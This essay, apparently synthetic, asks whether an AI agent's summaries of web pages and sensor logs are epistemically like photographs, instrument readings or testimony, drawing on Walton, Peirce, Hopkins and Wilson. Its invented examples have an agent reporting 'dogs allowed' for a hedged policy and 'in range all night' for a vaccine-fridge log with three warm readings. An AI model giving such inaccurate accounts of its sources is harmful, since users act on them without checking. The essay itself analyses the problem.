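# Are an AI Agent's Reports of What It Saw More Like Photographs or Like Testimony?

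## How an agent turns a page or a sensor log into a report

An AI agent is a program built around a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it), with tools that let it fetch web pages, open files, run commands and take screenshots. People give agents tasks that once required them to look for themselves, such as comparing rental listings, going through a contract or checking what a sensor recorded overnight. The agent returns a few sentences. These sentences are the agent report, and the page, document, scene or sensor record they describe is the source. Users often act on the report without opening the source, because they used the agent to avoid that effort.

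An agent's report resembles a photograph in that a machine produces it, and testimony in that it consists of sentences. A camera's workings tie the picture to the scene in front of the lens. In testimony, a speaker tells someone that something is so and asks to be believed on their word. Both are familiar kinds of evidence, but philosophers give different accounts of when a person may rely on each.

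### Two examples

In an invented example, a tenant with a dog asks an agent to check a rental page. The page reads "dogs considered case by case, deposit €300", and the agent reports "dogs allowed with a €300 deposit". The agent gets the deposit right but reports permission when the landlord has only agreed to consider the dog. The tenant may now give notice on the old flat, believing that the new one will accept the dog.

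In the other case, a clinic keeps vaccines in a fridge that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. A sensor records the temperature every five minutes for twelve hours, and 3 of its 144 readings are above 8. When a nurse asks the agent how the night went, it reports "in range all night". The report fits 98 per cent of the readings, but it is false because a single reading outside the range falsifies a claim about the whole night.

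A landlord wrote the rental page, so it could be out of date or dishonest before any agent reads it. The fridge log contains temperature readings that a circuit took from a probe and saved to a file. A reading can be wrong, for example because someone placed the probe too close to the door, but it can't be insincere, because nobody asserted it. So the report the tenant gets draws on a human speaker's claims whether or not the agent is itself a speaker, while the report the nurse gets has a speaker only if the agent is one.

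### From source to report

The agent first has to get the source, and the simplest way is to download its text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation for developers who build on the company's model Claude, describes a service that retrieves the text at a web address and extracts text from PDFs. The service does not run JavaScript, the code many sites use to assemble their pages in the visitor's browser, so those pages arrive incomplete. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, one person's published trials, a long tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. "Claude-interpreted" means that the tester relied on Claude's own account of what had arrived, so that finding is itself an agent report. The service also stores copies of pages to save time and may return an old one. If a landlord changed "dogs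 welcome" to "considered case by case" this morning, the agent could still receive yesterday's wording.

Other agents operate a browser. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* offers the model a page in several forms. One is the accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's links, buttons and text, of the kind that screen readers for blind users rely on. Another is plain text that favours the main article, and a third is a screenshot of the browser window. The tree often has no useful entry for embedded video or for anything the site draws on a canvas, such as the temperature charts on many dashboards. The plain text could omit a side panel with the pet policy, and the screenshot omits anything below the bottom edge of the window.

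The capture is the stored copy of whatever the agent receives, such as page text, a screenshot or a log file. It is to the report roughly what the exposure in a camera is to the finished print. The philosopher Dawn Wilson describes the relation between exposure and print with the terms "register" and "rendering".

Next, software converts the capture into tokens, the units a language model works on. A text token is often a word or part of one. Web pages usually lose their formatting on the way. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a developer's inspection of Anthropic's agent for programmers, found a converter that turned each page into Markdown, a much plainer format. Such a conversion tends to remove colour and position, so a line that the site greys out because the offer has lapsed looks like any other line.

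Images become tokens too. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that Claude processes a picture in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and that large pictures are shrunk first. An image of 3840 by 2160 pixels becomes 2576 by 1449 on the newer models, about 45 per cent of the original pixels, and 1456 by 819 on the older ones, about 14 per cent. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible. OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, lists small text, approximate counting and graphs that rely on solid, dashed and dotted lines among its models' weak points. A chart of the fridge's overnight temperatures, with small figures on the axis, a dashed line at 8 °C and three points slightly above it, would involve all three weak points. Some of the loss depends on settings, and OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends one that keeps screenshots of up to 10.24 million pixels at full resolution.

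A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at a time, and long material costs money to process even when it fits, so agents cut, filter and condense it.

Cutting is the crudest of these. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default returns at most 25,000 tokens of a text file in one call, and when a file is longer, the model receives the first page with a notice that the view is partial. The clinic's 144 lines fit easily, but a year of readings at the same interval would come to 105,120 lines and exceed the limit. On web pages, menus and product links often come first and take up much of the space allowed. Agent Ecosystem Testing measured a short documentation page of 25,925 characters and found the first heading at character 21,009; on a long page, 97.5 per cent of the text came before the first heading. With a tight limit on length, the retrieved text ended among the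 navigation links and included none of the tutorial.

Filtering is more selective, and its failures are harder to notice. The newer version of Anthropic's fetch service lets Claude write a small program that picks out relevant passages before anything reaches the context window. This program can miss what matters. For example, if it searches the fridge log for the word "alarm", but the logger writes that word only after an hour above the limit, a shorter rise in temperature won't appear in the results. It is then easy to conclude that the fridge stayed within the limit all night. Similarly, Anthropic notes that earlier versions of Claude Code returned "No files found" for a malformed search pattern, even when the files contained the text.

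In another arrangement, the agent that writes the report never receives the page and works from another model's report of it. For most web pages, the main model in Claude Code sends a question to a separate model call, which reads the page and returns an answer. Anthropic warns users that the answer can leave out anything on the page that the question did not cover. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* describes a version in which the second model was small and fast, with instructions to be concise and to quote no more than 125 characters at a time. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses the same design by default. If the question was "Are dogs allowed, and what is the deposit?", the second model may have dropped "case by case" by returning a short answer such as "Yes, €300", which the main model then passed on accurately to the tenant.

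Long tasks also require condensing the conversation itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how Claude writes a summary that replaces older turns, and its *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results, including file contents, once the context passes a threshold. An agent that opened the fridge log early in a long job may therefore write its report with only a summary of the log in its context. An accurate summary can still leave out important readings. If 141 readings were 5 °C and three were 9 °C, a summary that gave only the night's average would report 5.1 °C, which is within range. A person can't always check what was kept, because the condensed item that OpenAI's system produces is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable", according to the company.

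The model then writes the report by using all the tokens in its context to compute a probability for every possible next token, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. Those probabilities depend on the captured source, the user's question, the developer's instructions and the patterns the model learned in training. For example, most rental listings that name a pet deposit allow pets, so a model that has learned this pattern may well write "allowed" where the page has "considered". Writing can therefore add information, whereas the earlier steps mostly lose it. The word "allowed" appears nowhere on the rental page, and no single reading in the log amounts to "all night". How often models make such additions has to be measured, and the rates vary a good deal.

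Anthropic's *Computer use tool* says the cycle of tool call and result repeats until the model requests no further action and returns a text response to the user. Many users see only that text. Citations to particular passages are optional in Anthropic's fetch service. In Claude Code's terminal, a keystroke shows the main model's query about a page and the answer it received, but not the page itself. The nurse who reads "in range all night" cannot tell whether the agent received half the log, searched it for the wrong term, worked from a shrunken chart, or had all 144 readings in its context and wrote "all" when it should have written "nearly all".

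### Three ways of learning about something out of sight

People can find out about things they cannot see directly in at least three ways, and the nurse could use any of them. The first is to look with an aid. She could look through the glass door with a torch, or watch the fridge from her office through a system of mirrors. In both cases she sees the fridge itself, and she is still the one who recognises that the door is ajar.

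She could read the display on the fridge. She perceives the display, not the cold, and the reading "5.1" leads her to a belief about the vaccines only because she trusts the thermometer to work. Philosophers call this an instrument-based belief. She can form it without any view about what anyone thinks or intends.

Or a colleague from the night shift could tell her that the fridge was fine. Now she relies on another person, who noticed certain things, formed an opinion and chose to express it. She has to understand the words and take the colleague to be vouching for them.

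An agent's report looks like the colleague's remark but comes from a device, like the reading on the display. Whether it belongs with either is unsettled. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. They also note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs, or intentions to communicate, in the way humans do. If those scholars are right, the nurse has a remark in front of her that nobody made. People say that an agent "reads" and "tells", but they also say that a clock tells the time, so these verbs do not settle the question.

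### Warrant, defeaters and dependence

A warrant is whatever makes it reasonable for a user to believe a report. The tenant's warrant might be that the agent got the last twenty listings right, or that its report quotes the page. Warrant does not guarantee truth, so the nurse may reasonably believe that the fridge stayed in range when it did not.

A defeater is a fact or reason that removes or weakens a warrant. Some defeaters are evidence that the report is false, such as a log entry of 8.6 °C. Others cast doubt on how the report was produced without indicating whether it is true. For example, a notice that the agent received only part of the log gives the nurse no reason to think that the fridge got warm, but she can no longer rely on the report.

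A report depends counterfactually on its source if it would have been different had the source been different. The fridge report did not depend in this way on whether the readings stayed in range. The agent reported "in range all night" when three readings had gone above 8, and it would presumably have reported the same if none had. An agent that behaves like this is no help even on nights when its report is true. A report can also depend on one feature of its source but not on another. If the rental page had asked for a €400 deposit, the report would very likely have given €400, so it depended on the page for the deposit. But it did not depend on whether the page allowed dogs or only offered to consider them.

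Photographs and testimony can both depend in this way on what they are about, but people check them for failures differently. We check cameras for faults and tampering, such as a dirty lens, a wrong clock or an altered file. We check speakers for competence and honesty, asking whether they were in a position to know and whether they had a reason to mislead. A nurse who treats the agent as a camera will ask whether the whole log reached the model and how the system performs on test logs with known faults. If she treats it as a witness, she will ask whether it understands what counts as a breach and whether anything, such as a developer's instruction to sound reassuring, might slant its answer.

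The classification is useful because a track record covers only the cases someone has tested, and a user with a new kind of page needs some idea of what could go wrong. Marchal and colleagues lean toward the opposing view, that only the track record counts. They place their approach close to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. On that view, a system can yield justified outputs without understanding anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. In the rental example, a check for faults and tampering could find nothing wrong, because the page downloaded whole, nobody interfered with the file and every component ran as its designers intended. Yet a hedged statement on the page became a permission in the report. In a human go-between we would call that careless reading, a failure of competence, but it is disputed whether an agent reads in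 the sense that would make the charge apply.

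## The view that reports are like photographs

Newspapers and courts accept photographs as evidence where they would not accept drawings of the same scene, and philosophers have tried to explain why. Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, gave the boldest explanation, that photographs are transparent, meaning that people literally see things through them. Someone who looks at an old family snapshot sees the dead relative, not just a substitute. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton (1986) said that he occasionally saw his great-grandfather, who died before Walton was born, by looking at photographs of him. Mizrahi (2021) later defended the thesis in *Seeing Through Photographs*.

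The argument's two main premises do not mention pictures, and an agent's report seems to satisfy both, although nobody would say that the nurse sees the fridge in the words "in range all night".

### Walton's argument

The first premise is that a photograph depends counterfactually on its object. If the great-grandfather had smiled, the picture would have shown a smile. A careful portrait can meet this condition too, since a painter who wants a likeness will paint a smiling sitter smiling.

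According to the second premise, a photograph's dependence on its object does not involve anyone's beliefs about the object. A painter paints a smile because she has noticed one, whereas in a camera, light from the face forms the image whatever the photographer thinks is there. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) quotes a later formulation that works as a test for this belief-independence: whether the picture would still change if the object changed but everyone's beliefs stayed the same.

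Mirrors and telescopes meet both conditions, and people readily say that they see things with them. A telescope shows stars as they were long ago, so a delay between the object and the viewing does not rule out seeing. Walton concluded that photographs, unlike paintings, are also aids to vision. He claimed only that the two conditions are necessary for seeing, and he added a third, about the kinds of mistakes people make, which rules out written descriptions.

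The second condition matters because of what the viewer has to rely on. Abell, in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, retells Walton's example of an explorer who comes back from the jungle with sketches or photographs of a dinosaur. Either might convince people at home, but with the sketches they rely on the explorer's belief that there was a dinosaur. If he had mistaken the dinosaur for a rock, he would have drawn a rock, but his camera would still have recorded a dinosaur.

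People who look at the pictures still have to trust that they are photographs and that nobody tampered with the film. Magnus replies that this trust does not turn a photograph into testimony. A viewer may take the explorer's word that the picture is genuine without taking his word that there was a dinosaur, and could investigate the film's history instead of asking him.

Photographers also affect the picture by choosing where to point the camera, how to set it, what to crop and which areas to darken in printing. Abell accepts this but argues that such choices leave the picture's dependence on the object in place. A photographer can break that dependence only by overriding the mechanism, for instance by painting over the print, and the result is then no longer purely a photograph.

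### The rental page and the fridge log

Once the landlord has published the rental page, no person forms a view of what it says until the tenant reads the agent's report. A service downloads the text, a converter strips the formatting and a model computes the answer. The developers have beliefs about web pages in general, but none about this one. Their decisions about length limits and filters resemble a photographer's decisions about lens and frame, in that they determine how much of the source can show up. (Whether the model itself has beliefs that come between page and report is a separate dispute.)

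The page expresses the landlord's beliefs, just as a handwritten letter expresses its writer's. Someone looking at a photograph of the letter relies on the camera for the wording and on the writer for its truth. If reports are like photographs, the tenant relies on the agent only for what is on the page, and on the landlord for whether it is true.

The number of processing steps does not matter either, so long as each is mechanical. Magnus points to a portrait of the young Abraham Lincoln that *McClure's Magazine* printed in the 1890s, a halftone reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype (an early kind of photograph on a metal plate). If people can see Lincoln in the daguerreotype, he argues, they can see him in the reproduction and in a digital scan of it. By the same reasoning, a rental page could pass through a plainer format, a sequence of tokens and a second model's answer without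 anyone's beliefs affecting the result.

A single human step in the process would change that. Hopkins notes in *Factive Pictorial Experience* that a hand-drawn copy of an accurate photograph can be wrong, because the copyist may mistake what the photograph shows. Suppose a night worker had read the fridge's display every hour and written the figures in a notebook, and the agent had worked from the notebook. The nurse would then depend on the worker's eyesight and honesty, even if every other step was mechanical.

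An automatic log lets the nurse learn something that no person knew. Magnus quotes the nineteenth-century writer Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed that a painting contains only what the artist had already seen, while a photograph can hold details that everyone has missed. Nobody looked at the log between evening and morning, so if the agent had correctly reported three readings above 8 °C, the nurse would have learned something that no colleague could have told her.

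Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, make a similar point about unattended cameras. Such a camera can record something nobody saw, whereas an accurate drawing requires that somebody saw it. They add that accurate drawings made by machines would be as epistemically valuable as photographs if people came to recognise them as a category. An agent's report has a similar advantage when it accurately describes a log that no person has opened.

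### A portrait of Lincoln without a camera

All of this assumes that a system trained on human writings and pictures can still be mechanical in the relevant sense. Magnus tested this assumption by asking Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written prompts, for a historically accurate portrait of Lincoln in a funny hat. The first result was a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pompom at the back of his head.

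He argues that the face has the same mechanical quality as a photograph. His own beliefs about Lincoln's features did not shape it, since he only typed a prompt. The engineers' beliefs did influence the picture, but they were about algorithms and data sets, not Lincoln. The face also depends counterfactually on Lincoln. The training data included photographs of him, so if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the generated nose would probably look different.

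Magnus considers several reasons to deny that looking at an AI-generated image of Lincoln is like seeing him in a photograph. People often generate many images and keep the one that looks right to them, which lets their beliefs influence the result, but Magnus kept the first. The training data probably included paintings of Lincoln, which would add a small human element, but someone could train a similar system on photographs alone. The reason he accepts is that these systems also make mistakes that come from the wording of the prompt, which is relevant to Walton's third condition. He does not dispute that the process is mechanical.

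Magnus sets text-producing models aside, but his reasoning about beliefs also applies to them. An agent's report has a better claim to being like a photograph than the Lincoln portrait does in one respect, because the rental page is in the model's context when it writes the report, whereas Lincoln's photographs affected the portrait only through training.

However, nobody believed that Lincoln wore a pompom, so it was as free of human belief as the nose, yet it gave no information about Lincoln. The same may be true of the word "allowed" in the tenant's report. Belief-independence protects a user from other people's mistakes about the source, but it does not make every word of a report depend on the source. The photograph view is therefore stronger for the €300 deposit than for the permission.

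### Whether people see through photographs

Most philosophers who have discussed Walton's conclusion reject it, usually for the reason given by Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll, who argued that seeing an object involves knowing roughly where it is in relation to oneself. A person who sees a cup on the table can reach for it, but someone looking at a photograph of Lincoln knows only where the photograph is and learns almost nothing about where Lincoln is.

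Walton answered in 1997 with two cases about a carnation, which Cohen and Meskin describe. In the first, a long series of mirrors reflects the carnation to the viewer. He does not know how many mirrors there are or how they are placed, so he has no idea in which direction the carnation lies. In the second, the carnation is right in front of him, but he suspects there are mirrors around and cannot tell whether he is looking at a reflection. Walton held that the viewer sees the carnation in both cases. If so, seeing a thing cannot require knowing where it is. Currie was willing to deny that the viewer sees the carnation in the first case, and it is hard to find an argument that would persuade either side.

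Cohen and Meskin agree with Walton about the carnations but still reject transparency. They think Currie and Carroll are wrong to make the requirement about the viewer's beliefs. Someone who comes to doubt everything will lose his belief that a flower is four feet away, but he will still see the flower. Animals and newborn babies may have no beliefs about location at all, yet presumably they see.

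So they replace belief with information, in a sense that the philosopher Fred Dretske adapted from the mathematical theory of communication. One thing carries information about another, whatever anyone believes about either, when there is an objective probabilistic link between them that also supports counterfactuals. A thermometer reading of 72 °F carries information about the room if the room is much more likely to be at 72 °F given that reading than given some other reading, and if the reading would have been higher had the room been warmer. The thermometer carries no information about a second room down the corridor that happens to be at 72 °F too, because a change in that room's temperature would not change the reading.

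On their account, then, seeing an object requires a visual process that carries information about where the object is in relation to the viewer. Mirrors meet this condition, even in a long and confusing series, because moving the carnation would change the image. Photographs don't meet it, because a man can carry his grandmother's picture across town and the picture stays the same while his position relative to her changes. Live video also fails, even over a direct cable to one fixed monitor, because someone could use a longer cable to move the monitor twenty feet without altering the image.

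Nanay (2010), in *Transparency and Sensorimotor Contingencies*, thinks this condition is still too strict. People who look at a single point of light in a dark room judge it to be about 60 centimetres away, whatever its real distance. Their experience carries no information about how far away the light is, yet they surely see it. Cohen and Meskin might answer that the experience carries information about direction, but Nanay proposes a weaker condition that avoids the problem. The viewer must be able to move in at least one way that would make their view of the object change continuously. A star meets this condition because it would look bigger to someone who travelled towards it, but Lincoln in a photograph does not, because no movement of the viewer changes the view of him.

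Walton's literal claim therefore faces serious objections even if his carnation cases succeed. But the claim matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on a report. As Abell points out, short-sighted and colour-blind people see things too, and their vision can be unreliable evidence. Even if the nurse could literally see the fridge through a report, she would still need to know how well she was seeing it.

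### Information without sight

According to Cohen and Meskin, photographs give information about how a thing looks without information about where it is. They call anything that does this a "spatially agnostic informant". A mirror shows a carnation only while the flower, mirror and viewer are in suitable positions. A photograph doesn't have this requirement, so it works where mirrors, telescopes and the naked eye are no use. This practical advantage does not depend on anyone seeing the object through the picture.

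An agent report has the same advantage. The nurse can read it at home and may learn from it about a fridge in another building. The definition of information doesn't require a picture either, since its standard illustration is a thermometer. A defender of the photograph view can therefore drop the claim that the reader literally sees the source and still hold that a report carries information about it.

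We can use a record of past cases to work out how much information a report carries. Suppose the fridge leaves its range on 10 nights in every 100. The agent reports "in range all night" on all 90 good nights and on 8 of the bad ones, and reports the breach on the other 2. Its "in range" report is then true 90 times out of 98, or about 92 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than the 90 per cent confidence the nurse could have had without any report. An agent that missed only one bad night in ten would raise her confidence to 99 per cent. A report of a breach would be conclusive from either agent.

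The example also shows why the definition needs its counterfactual part. On eight of the ten nights when the fridge got warm, the first agent reported "in range all night", just as it did on good nights. The report still looks informative if we compare only how likely the fridge is to have stayed in range given each report, since the probability is 92 per cent given "in range all night" and zero given the other report.

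Cohen and Meskin also explain why people give photographs more weight than accurate paintings, which can carry the same information. Viewers recognise photographs as such and believe that photographs in general carry information about how things looked. Someone who sees an accurate portrait usually knows only that it is a portrait, and portraits often flatter. Bird illustrations in field guides are an exception, because birdwatchers recognise the genre and expect it to be accurate. The weight people give photographs therefore depends partly on habits and history, and it could change.

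Agent reports do not come in recognisable kinds in this way. In the report "dogs allowed with a €300 deposit", the model copied the figure from the page but added the claim that dogs are allowed, and it states both in the same tone. Cohen and Meskin accept that a viewer who takes an altered photograph for an ordinary one will give it too much weight. A tenant who assumes the whole sentence was copied from the page makes the same mistake about the claim that dogs are allowed.

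The information-based version has its own problem, because it also fits some testimony. A careful and honest colleague's remarks carry information by the same definition, since she would have said so if the fridge had been warm. This doesn't trouble Cohen and Meskin, who never rested the value of photographs on the absence of human intentions, which they think affect every choice of lens. But anyone who wants to distinguish agent reports from testimony has to restore Walton's second premise. The claim is then that the report carries information about its source, and that it does so without relying on any person's belief about that source. This description fits a thermometer as well as it fits a photograph.

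### Thermometers, Geiger counters and reports

The philosopher Ernest Sosa argues that people are entitled to believe an instrument if it is reliable. An instrument displays a proposition, such as that the fridge is at 5.1 °C, and its user can gain knowledge from it if the instrument would not easily display a false one within its field. Sosa thinks testimony supports belief in much the same way, so on his account it matters less whether an agent is a device or a speaker.

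Sanford Goldberg pays more attention to the practices around instruments. People expect a thermometer to be reliable and readable by its intended users, and a user familiar with the practice may assume that a given thermometer meets both norms without testing it. Goldberg also draws a sharper line than Sosa does between instruments and speakers. Whether a hearer's belief is justified depends partly on how well the speaker thought, whereas a clock does no thinking that could affect whether its user's belief is justified.

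Both accounts fit the fridge's display more easily than they fit the agent. The display reports one quantity on one scale, so it makes sense to ask whether it is reliable. An agent reports on deposits, permissions, averages and whole nights, and it may be excellent on deposits and poor on whole nights. The practice of using agents is also much newer. A nurse knows roughly what standards a medical thermometer must meet before a clinic may use it, but she knows nothing comparable about the agent.

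*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) objects that instrument-based belief, although it allows for a non-human source, involves reading signs, not sentences. But the sentence form alone doesn't settle whether a report is an instrument reading, because a fridge alarm that displays "door open" is plainly an instrument. The alarm's designers chose that sentence and fixed the condition that triggers it, whereas nobody chose the agent's "in range all night" in advance or decided how many warm readings it may cover.

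Hopkins explains what such a device would need to match a photograph. A mental state is factive if a person can be in it only when things are as the state represents them. Seeing that the bus is full is factive, because nobody can see that the bus is full unless it is. Hopkins argues that film photography, when every part of it works properly, gives viewers factive pictorial experience, meaning that what they see in the picture is how things were.

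He needs an account of proper working that does not mention accuracy, or this would be true by definition, and he thinks film has one. The shutter should admit enough light to form a differentiated pattern, the lens should focus the rays, and the developer should leave the film in the chemicals for long enough. If all such norms are met, the photograph will be accurate. For a court artist, the only norm that would ensure accuracy is to draw things as they are, which assumes what it was supposed to explain.

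By this test, an agent looks more like the artist. The tenant's agent turned "considered" into "allowed" even though every component ran as designed. To rule out that error, its developers would have to add a norm such as "report what the page says".

Digital cameras have a milder form of the same problem. In many of them, each point on the sensor records only one of three colours, and software estimates the full colour from neighbouring points. The estimate can be wrong even when the camera is working as intended. Hopkins concludes that such photographs cannot give factive experience of colour, though they may still give it of features the camera records directly. An agent that copies the deposit and fills in the permission is in a similar position.

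People also use photographs differently from instrument readings. A Geiger counter, which measures radiation, is like a film camera in that it preserves information without depending on anyone's beliefs and is accurate when it works well. But Hopkins notes that nobody sees radiation in the reading. The user sees a number and forms a belief about the radiation using what she knows about the device. If she suspects that the counter runs low, she should believe the level is higher than it shows. But someone looking at a blurred photograph properly sees blurred objects in it, and only afterwards concludes that the real ones had sharp edges.

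The nurse is in the same position as someone reading a Geiger counter. She reads the agent's words without seeing the fridge, and what she should believe about the vaccines depends on what she knows about the agent. If she has found that it tends to miss short rises in temperature, she should take "in range all night" to mean that there was probably no long rise. Walton's two premises give her a reason to treat the agent as an instrument, but they don't make its report a picture of the fridge.

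## The view that reports are traces of their sources

The trace view compares an agent's report to a footprint, from which a tracker can learn that someone has passed without seeing the foot. This comparison is more modest than calling the report a picture of its source, so someone who gives up the picture view can still accept it. On this view, people trust a photograph because its object caused it, and they may trust an agent's report in the same way to the extent that the page or log caused it.

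### Icons, indices and symbols

The vocabulary comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in *What Is a Sign?* (1894) sorted signs by what connects them to the things they stand for. An icon, such as an artist's design for a statue, resembles its object. An index is physically connected to its object, as a weathercock is to the wind that turns it. A symbol means what it does because people use it that way, and most words are symbols.

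A photograph is both an icon and an index. It looks like its object, and Peirce attributed the likeness to how photographs are made, since they are "physically forced to correspond point by point to nature". The words "dogs allowed with a €300 deposit" are symbols and look nothing like what they describe. But a sign can belong to more than one kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, by 1903 Peirce doubted that there were any pure icons or indices. So a sentence may also be an index of the page that led to it.

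Peirce thought that words convey no information without help from indices. In his example, a man on a country road tells another that the owner of "that house" is the richest man in the area, and the other learns nothing until he has picked out the house on the hill. Similarly, "in range all night" informs the nurse only because she knows which fridge and which night she asked about. Peirce wrote in *On the Algebra of Logic* (1885) that an index "asserts nothing; it only says 'There!'" A line number in the fridge log would be close to a pure index, because it would only point the nurse to one reading. The agent's sentence makes a claim about all 144 readings.

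Causation alone does not distinguish photographs from testimony. In an earlier manuscript, *On the Nature of Signs* (1873), Peirce required every sign to have a real connection with its object. He found one even in a painted portrait, where the sitter's appearance affects the painter's mind, which in turn affects the picture. Similarly, a fact causes a perception, which causes a statement of that fact. When a night worker truthfully says that the fridge was fine, the statement is therefore a trace of the fridge in this broad sense.

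Predictions are less directly connected to the events they describe, because a future event cannot cause them. Peirce answered that whatever brings about the event also leads someone to predict it. An agent that wrote "in range all night" because medical fridges usually stay in range would be doing something like predicting, even though the night was over and the log was available.

### Bazin and the photographer's absence

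If a painting can be a trace too, defenders of photography's special authority need to explain what is different about the camera. The French film critic André Bazin gave an influential answer in *The Ontology of the Photographic Image* (1945). He linked the making of pictures to the wish behind Egyptian mummies, to preserve a person's bodily appearance against death. Photography, he thought, serves this wish in a new way because it works automatically. He believed that this "transference of reality from the thing to its reproduction" gave photographs a credibility no other pictures had. McKibbin, in *The Bazinian Real*, quotes Bazin's remark that all the arts depend on the presence of man and only photography gains from his absence.

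Later writers kept the idea but dropped some of the mysticism. *Digital Fabrication and its Meaning for Photography and Film* (Crippen, 2019) quotes the critic Susan Sontag, who compared a photograph to a footprint or a death mask. She wrote that a painting never does more than state an interpretation.

Crippen also describes a case that the philosopher Berys Gaut used against Walton. A radio link makes the hands of clock B follow those of clock A, so B depends on A mechanically and without anyone's interpretation. Yet few people would say they see clock A when they look at B. This is a problem for the claim that people see through photographs, but not for the trace view. Clock B is a trace of clock A, and anyone who knows about the radio link can use B to tell what A shows. An agent's report could be useful in the same way.

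### Faithful traces and false descriptions

Abell explains how traces can mislead. She distinguishes a picture's external object, the thing whose properties caused the marks on its surface, from its internal object, which is what it depicts. If the photographs of the first moon landing had been taken in a Hollywood studio, they would be faithful traces of the studio but would depict a landing that never took place. Abell accepts that photographs are always accurate about what caused them, as tree rings are about a tree's age, but she denies that what they depict must therefore be accurate.

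Similarly, the fridge report came from a log with three warm readings, but it describes a night without any.

A trace can also carry information that its reader cannot use. The colours of a photographic negative depend on the colours of the scene, but a lawyer who wanted a jury to know the colour of a car would show them the print. Suppose an agent writes "allowed" whenever a page says either "allowed" or "considered case by case". The word still carries information, because it rules out a flat refusal. A tenant who knew of this habit could read the report correctly, but one who didn't would take "allowed" in its ordinary sense and could form a false belief, even though the trace is dependable.

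### Register and rendering

Wilson (2022), in *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing*, argues that no photograph is imprinted in one step, the way a boot leaves its shape in snow. This conflicts with the account of Henry Fox Talbot, one of photography's inventors, who described his method as causing the image to fix itself on paper. Light falling on film leaves only microscopic specks of metal in the emulsion. In a digital camera, each point on the sensor builds up electrical charge from the light it receives, and the camera writes the results to a file.

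Wilson calls the specks or the file a register. She holds that it contains no image, not even an invisible one. An image exists only once chemicals or software render it from the register, and the rendering gives the image some of its features.

Her main example is a 2018 self-portrait by Vincent Duault. He photographed himself on film, developed the negative in the usual way and projected it onto photosensitive paper. He then painted developing fluid onto the paper with his fingers instead of immersing the whole sheet, applying it in layers in some places and not at all in others. The light had affected the whole sheet, but the finished picture has contours, contrasts and large gaps that Duault made.

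Wilson counts the result as a photograph in the full sense, but not as a record of what was in front of the camera. She requires every stage in making a record to be "witless", a term she takes from the philosopher John Kulvicki. People can take part in a witless process as long as they are indifferent to what it records, like a technician who times the chemical baths without looking at the picture. Choices can also enter before rendering, such as when a printer shades part of the paper during exposure.

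For an agent, the log is the capture and the report is the rendering. The 144 readings do not determine the wording of the report. From the same log, a model could write "three readings above 8 °C", "in range 98 per cent of the time" or "in range all night", and only the last is false. A digital signature or other proof that the log is authentic would therefore not show the nurse how well the model had rendered it.

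Kulvicki's account of recording also helps distinguish the copied words in a report from the new ones. He holds that a recording lets people reproduce a pattern, as a sound recording does when someone plays it back. The "€300" in the tenant's report reproduces a pattern on the rental page, but "allowed" does not. Summaries consist largely of new wording, because they are meant to leave things out and restate the rest. By Wilson's standard, then, an exact quotation can be a record of a page, while a summary is closer to Duault's print. The comparison is imperfect, because Duault decided where to put the developer, whereas nobody decided to change "considered" to "allowed".

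### What the report is a trace of

The page is only one cause of the report the tenant receives. Her question, the developer's instructions and the model's training data are others. A photograph also has several causes, including the film, the lens and the photographer, yet people call a portrait photograph a trace of the sitter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a molehill shows why this is reasonable. A molehill is a sign of moles because moles make such mounds. Its colour depends on the soil, so we can learn little about the mole from it. Different features of a single trace can have different causes, and each feature is informative about whatever it varies with.

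The same goes for "dogs allowed with a €300 deposit". The figure comes from the page, but the report mentions dogs rather than parking because the tenant asked about dogs. It may be one line long because a developer asked for short answers. If "allowed" came from the model's training, that word is mainly a trace of other people's listings.

A user cannot tell these causes apart by reading the report, especially when they agree. If the page had said "dogs allowed", the model might have taken "allowed" from the page or supplied it from habit, and the report would have been the same, and true, either way. The user could tell which had happened only by seeing what the model reports when the page says something else.

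### Craters on a blurred moon

Computational photography, in which software constructs much of the finished picture, creates the same difficulty for cameras. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) describes a Reddit user's test of Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra, a phone known for its sharp pictures of the moon. The user, ibreakphotos, blurred a photograph of the moon until the detail was gone, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with the phone. The new picture showed details that were not visible on the screen.

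Samsung (2024) explains that its phones have recognised the moon as an object since the Galaxy S21 series, and that they then apply a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning. According to the company's account, quoted in BGR's *Samsung Attempts To Explain Its Fake Moon Photos*, the camera merges several exposures into one bright picture, and the software then removes noise and enhances detail. Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations* reports that Samsung denied placing a ready-made image over the user's picture. The effect may vary between phones. When Tom's Guide repeated the test, the moon stayed fuzzy, and IBTimes UK's *Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra accused of capturing fake moon photos* suggests that a different software version could be why.

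Treccani (2024), in *A Noise Free Moon*, attributes such pictures more to a series of opaque operations than to the zoom lens that Samsung advertised. In Wilson's terms, the register held a pale blur and the craters were added at rendering. The craters were still traces of something, because the software had learned from many pictures of the moon, and so a chain of causes ran from the real craters through those pictures to the phone. But the craters in the picture did not depend on the screen in front of the lens.

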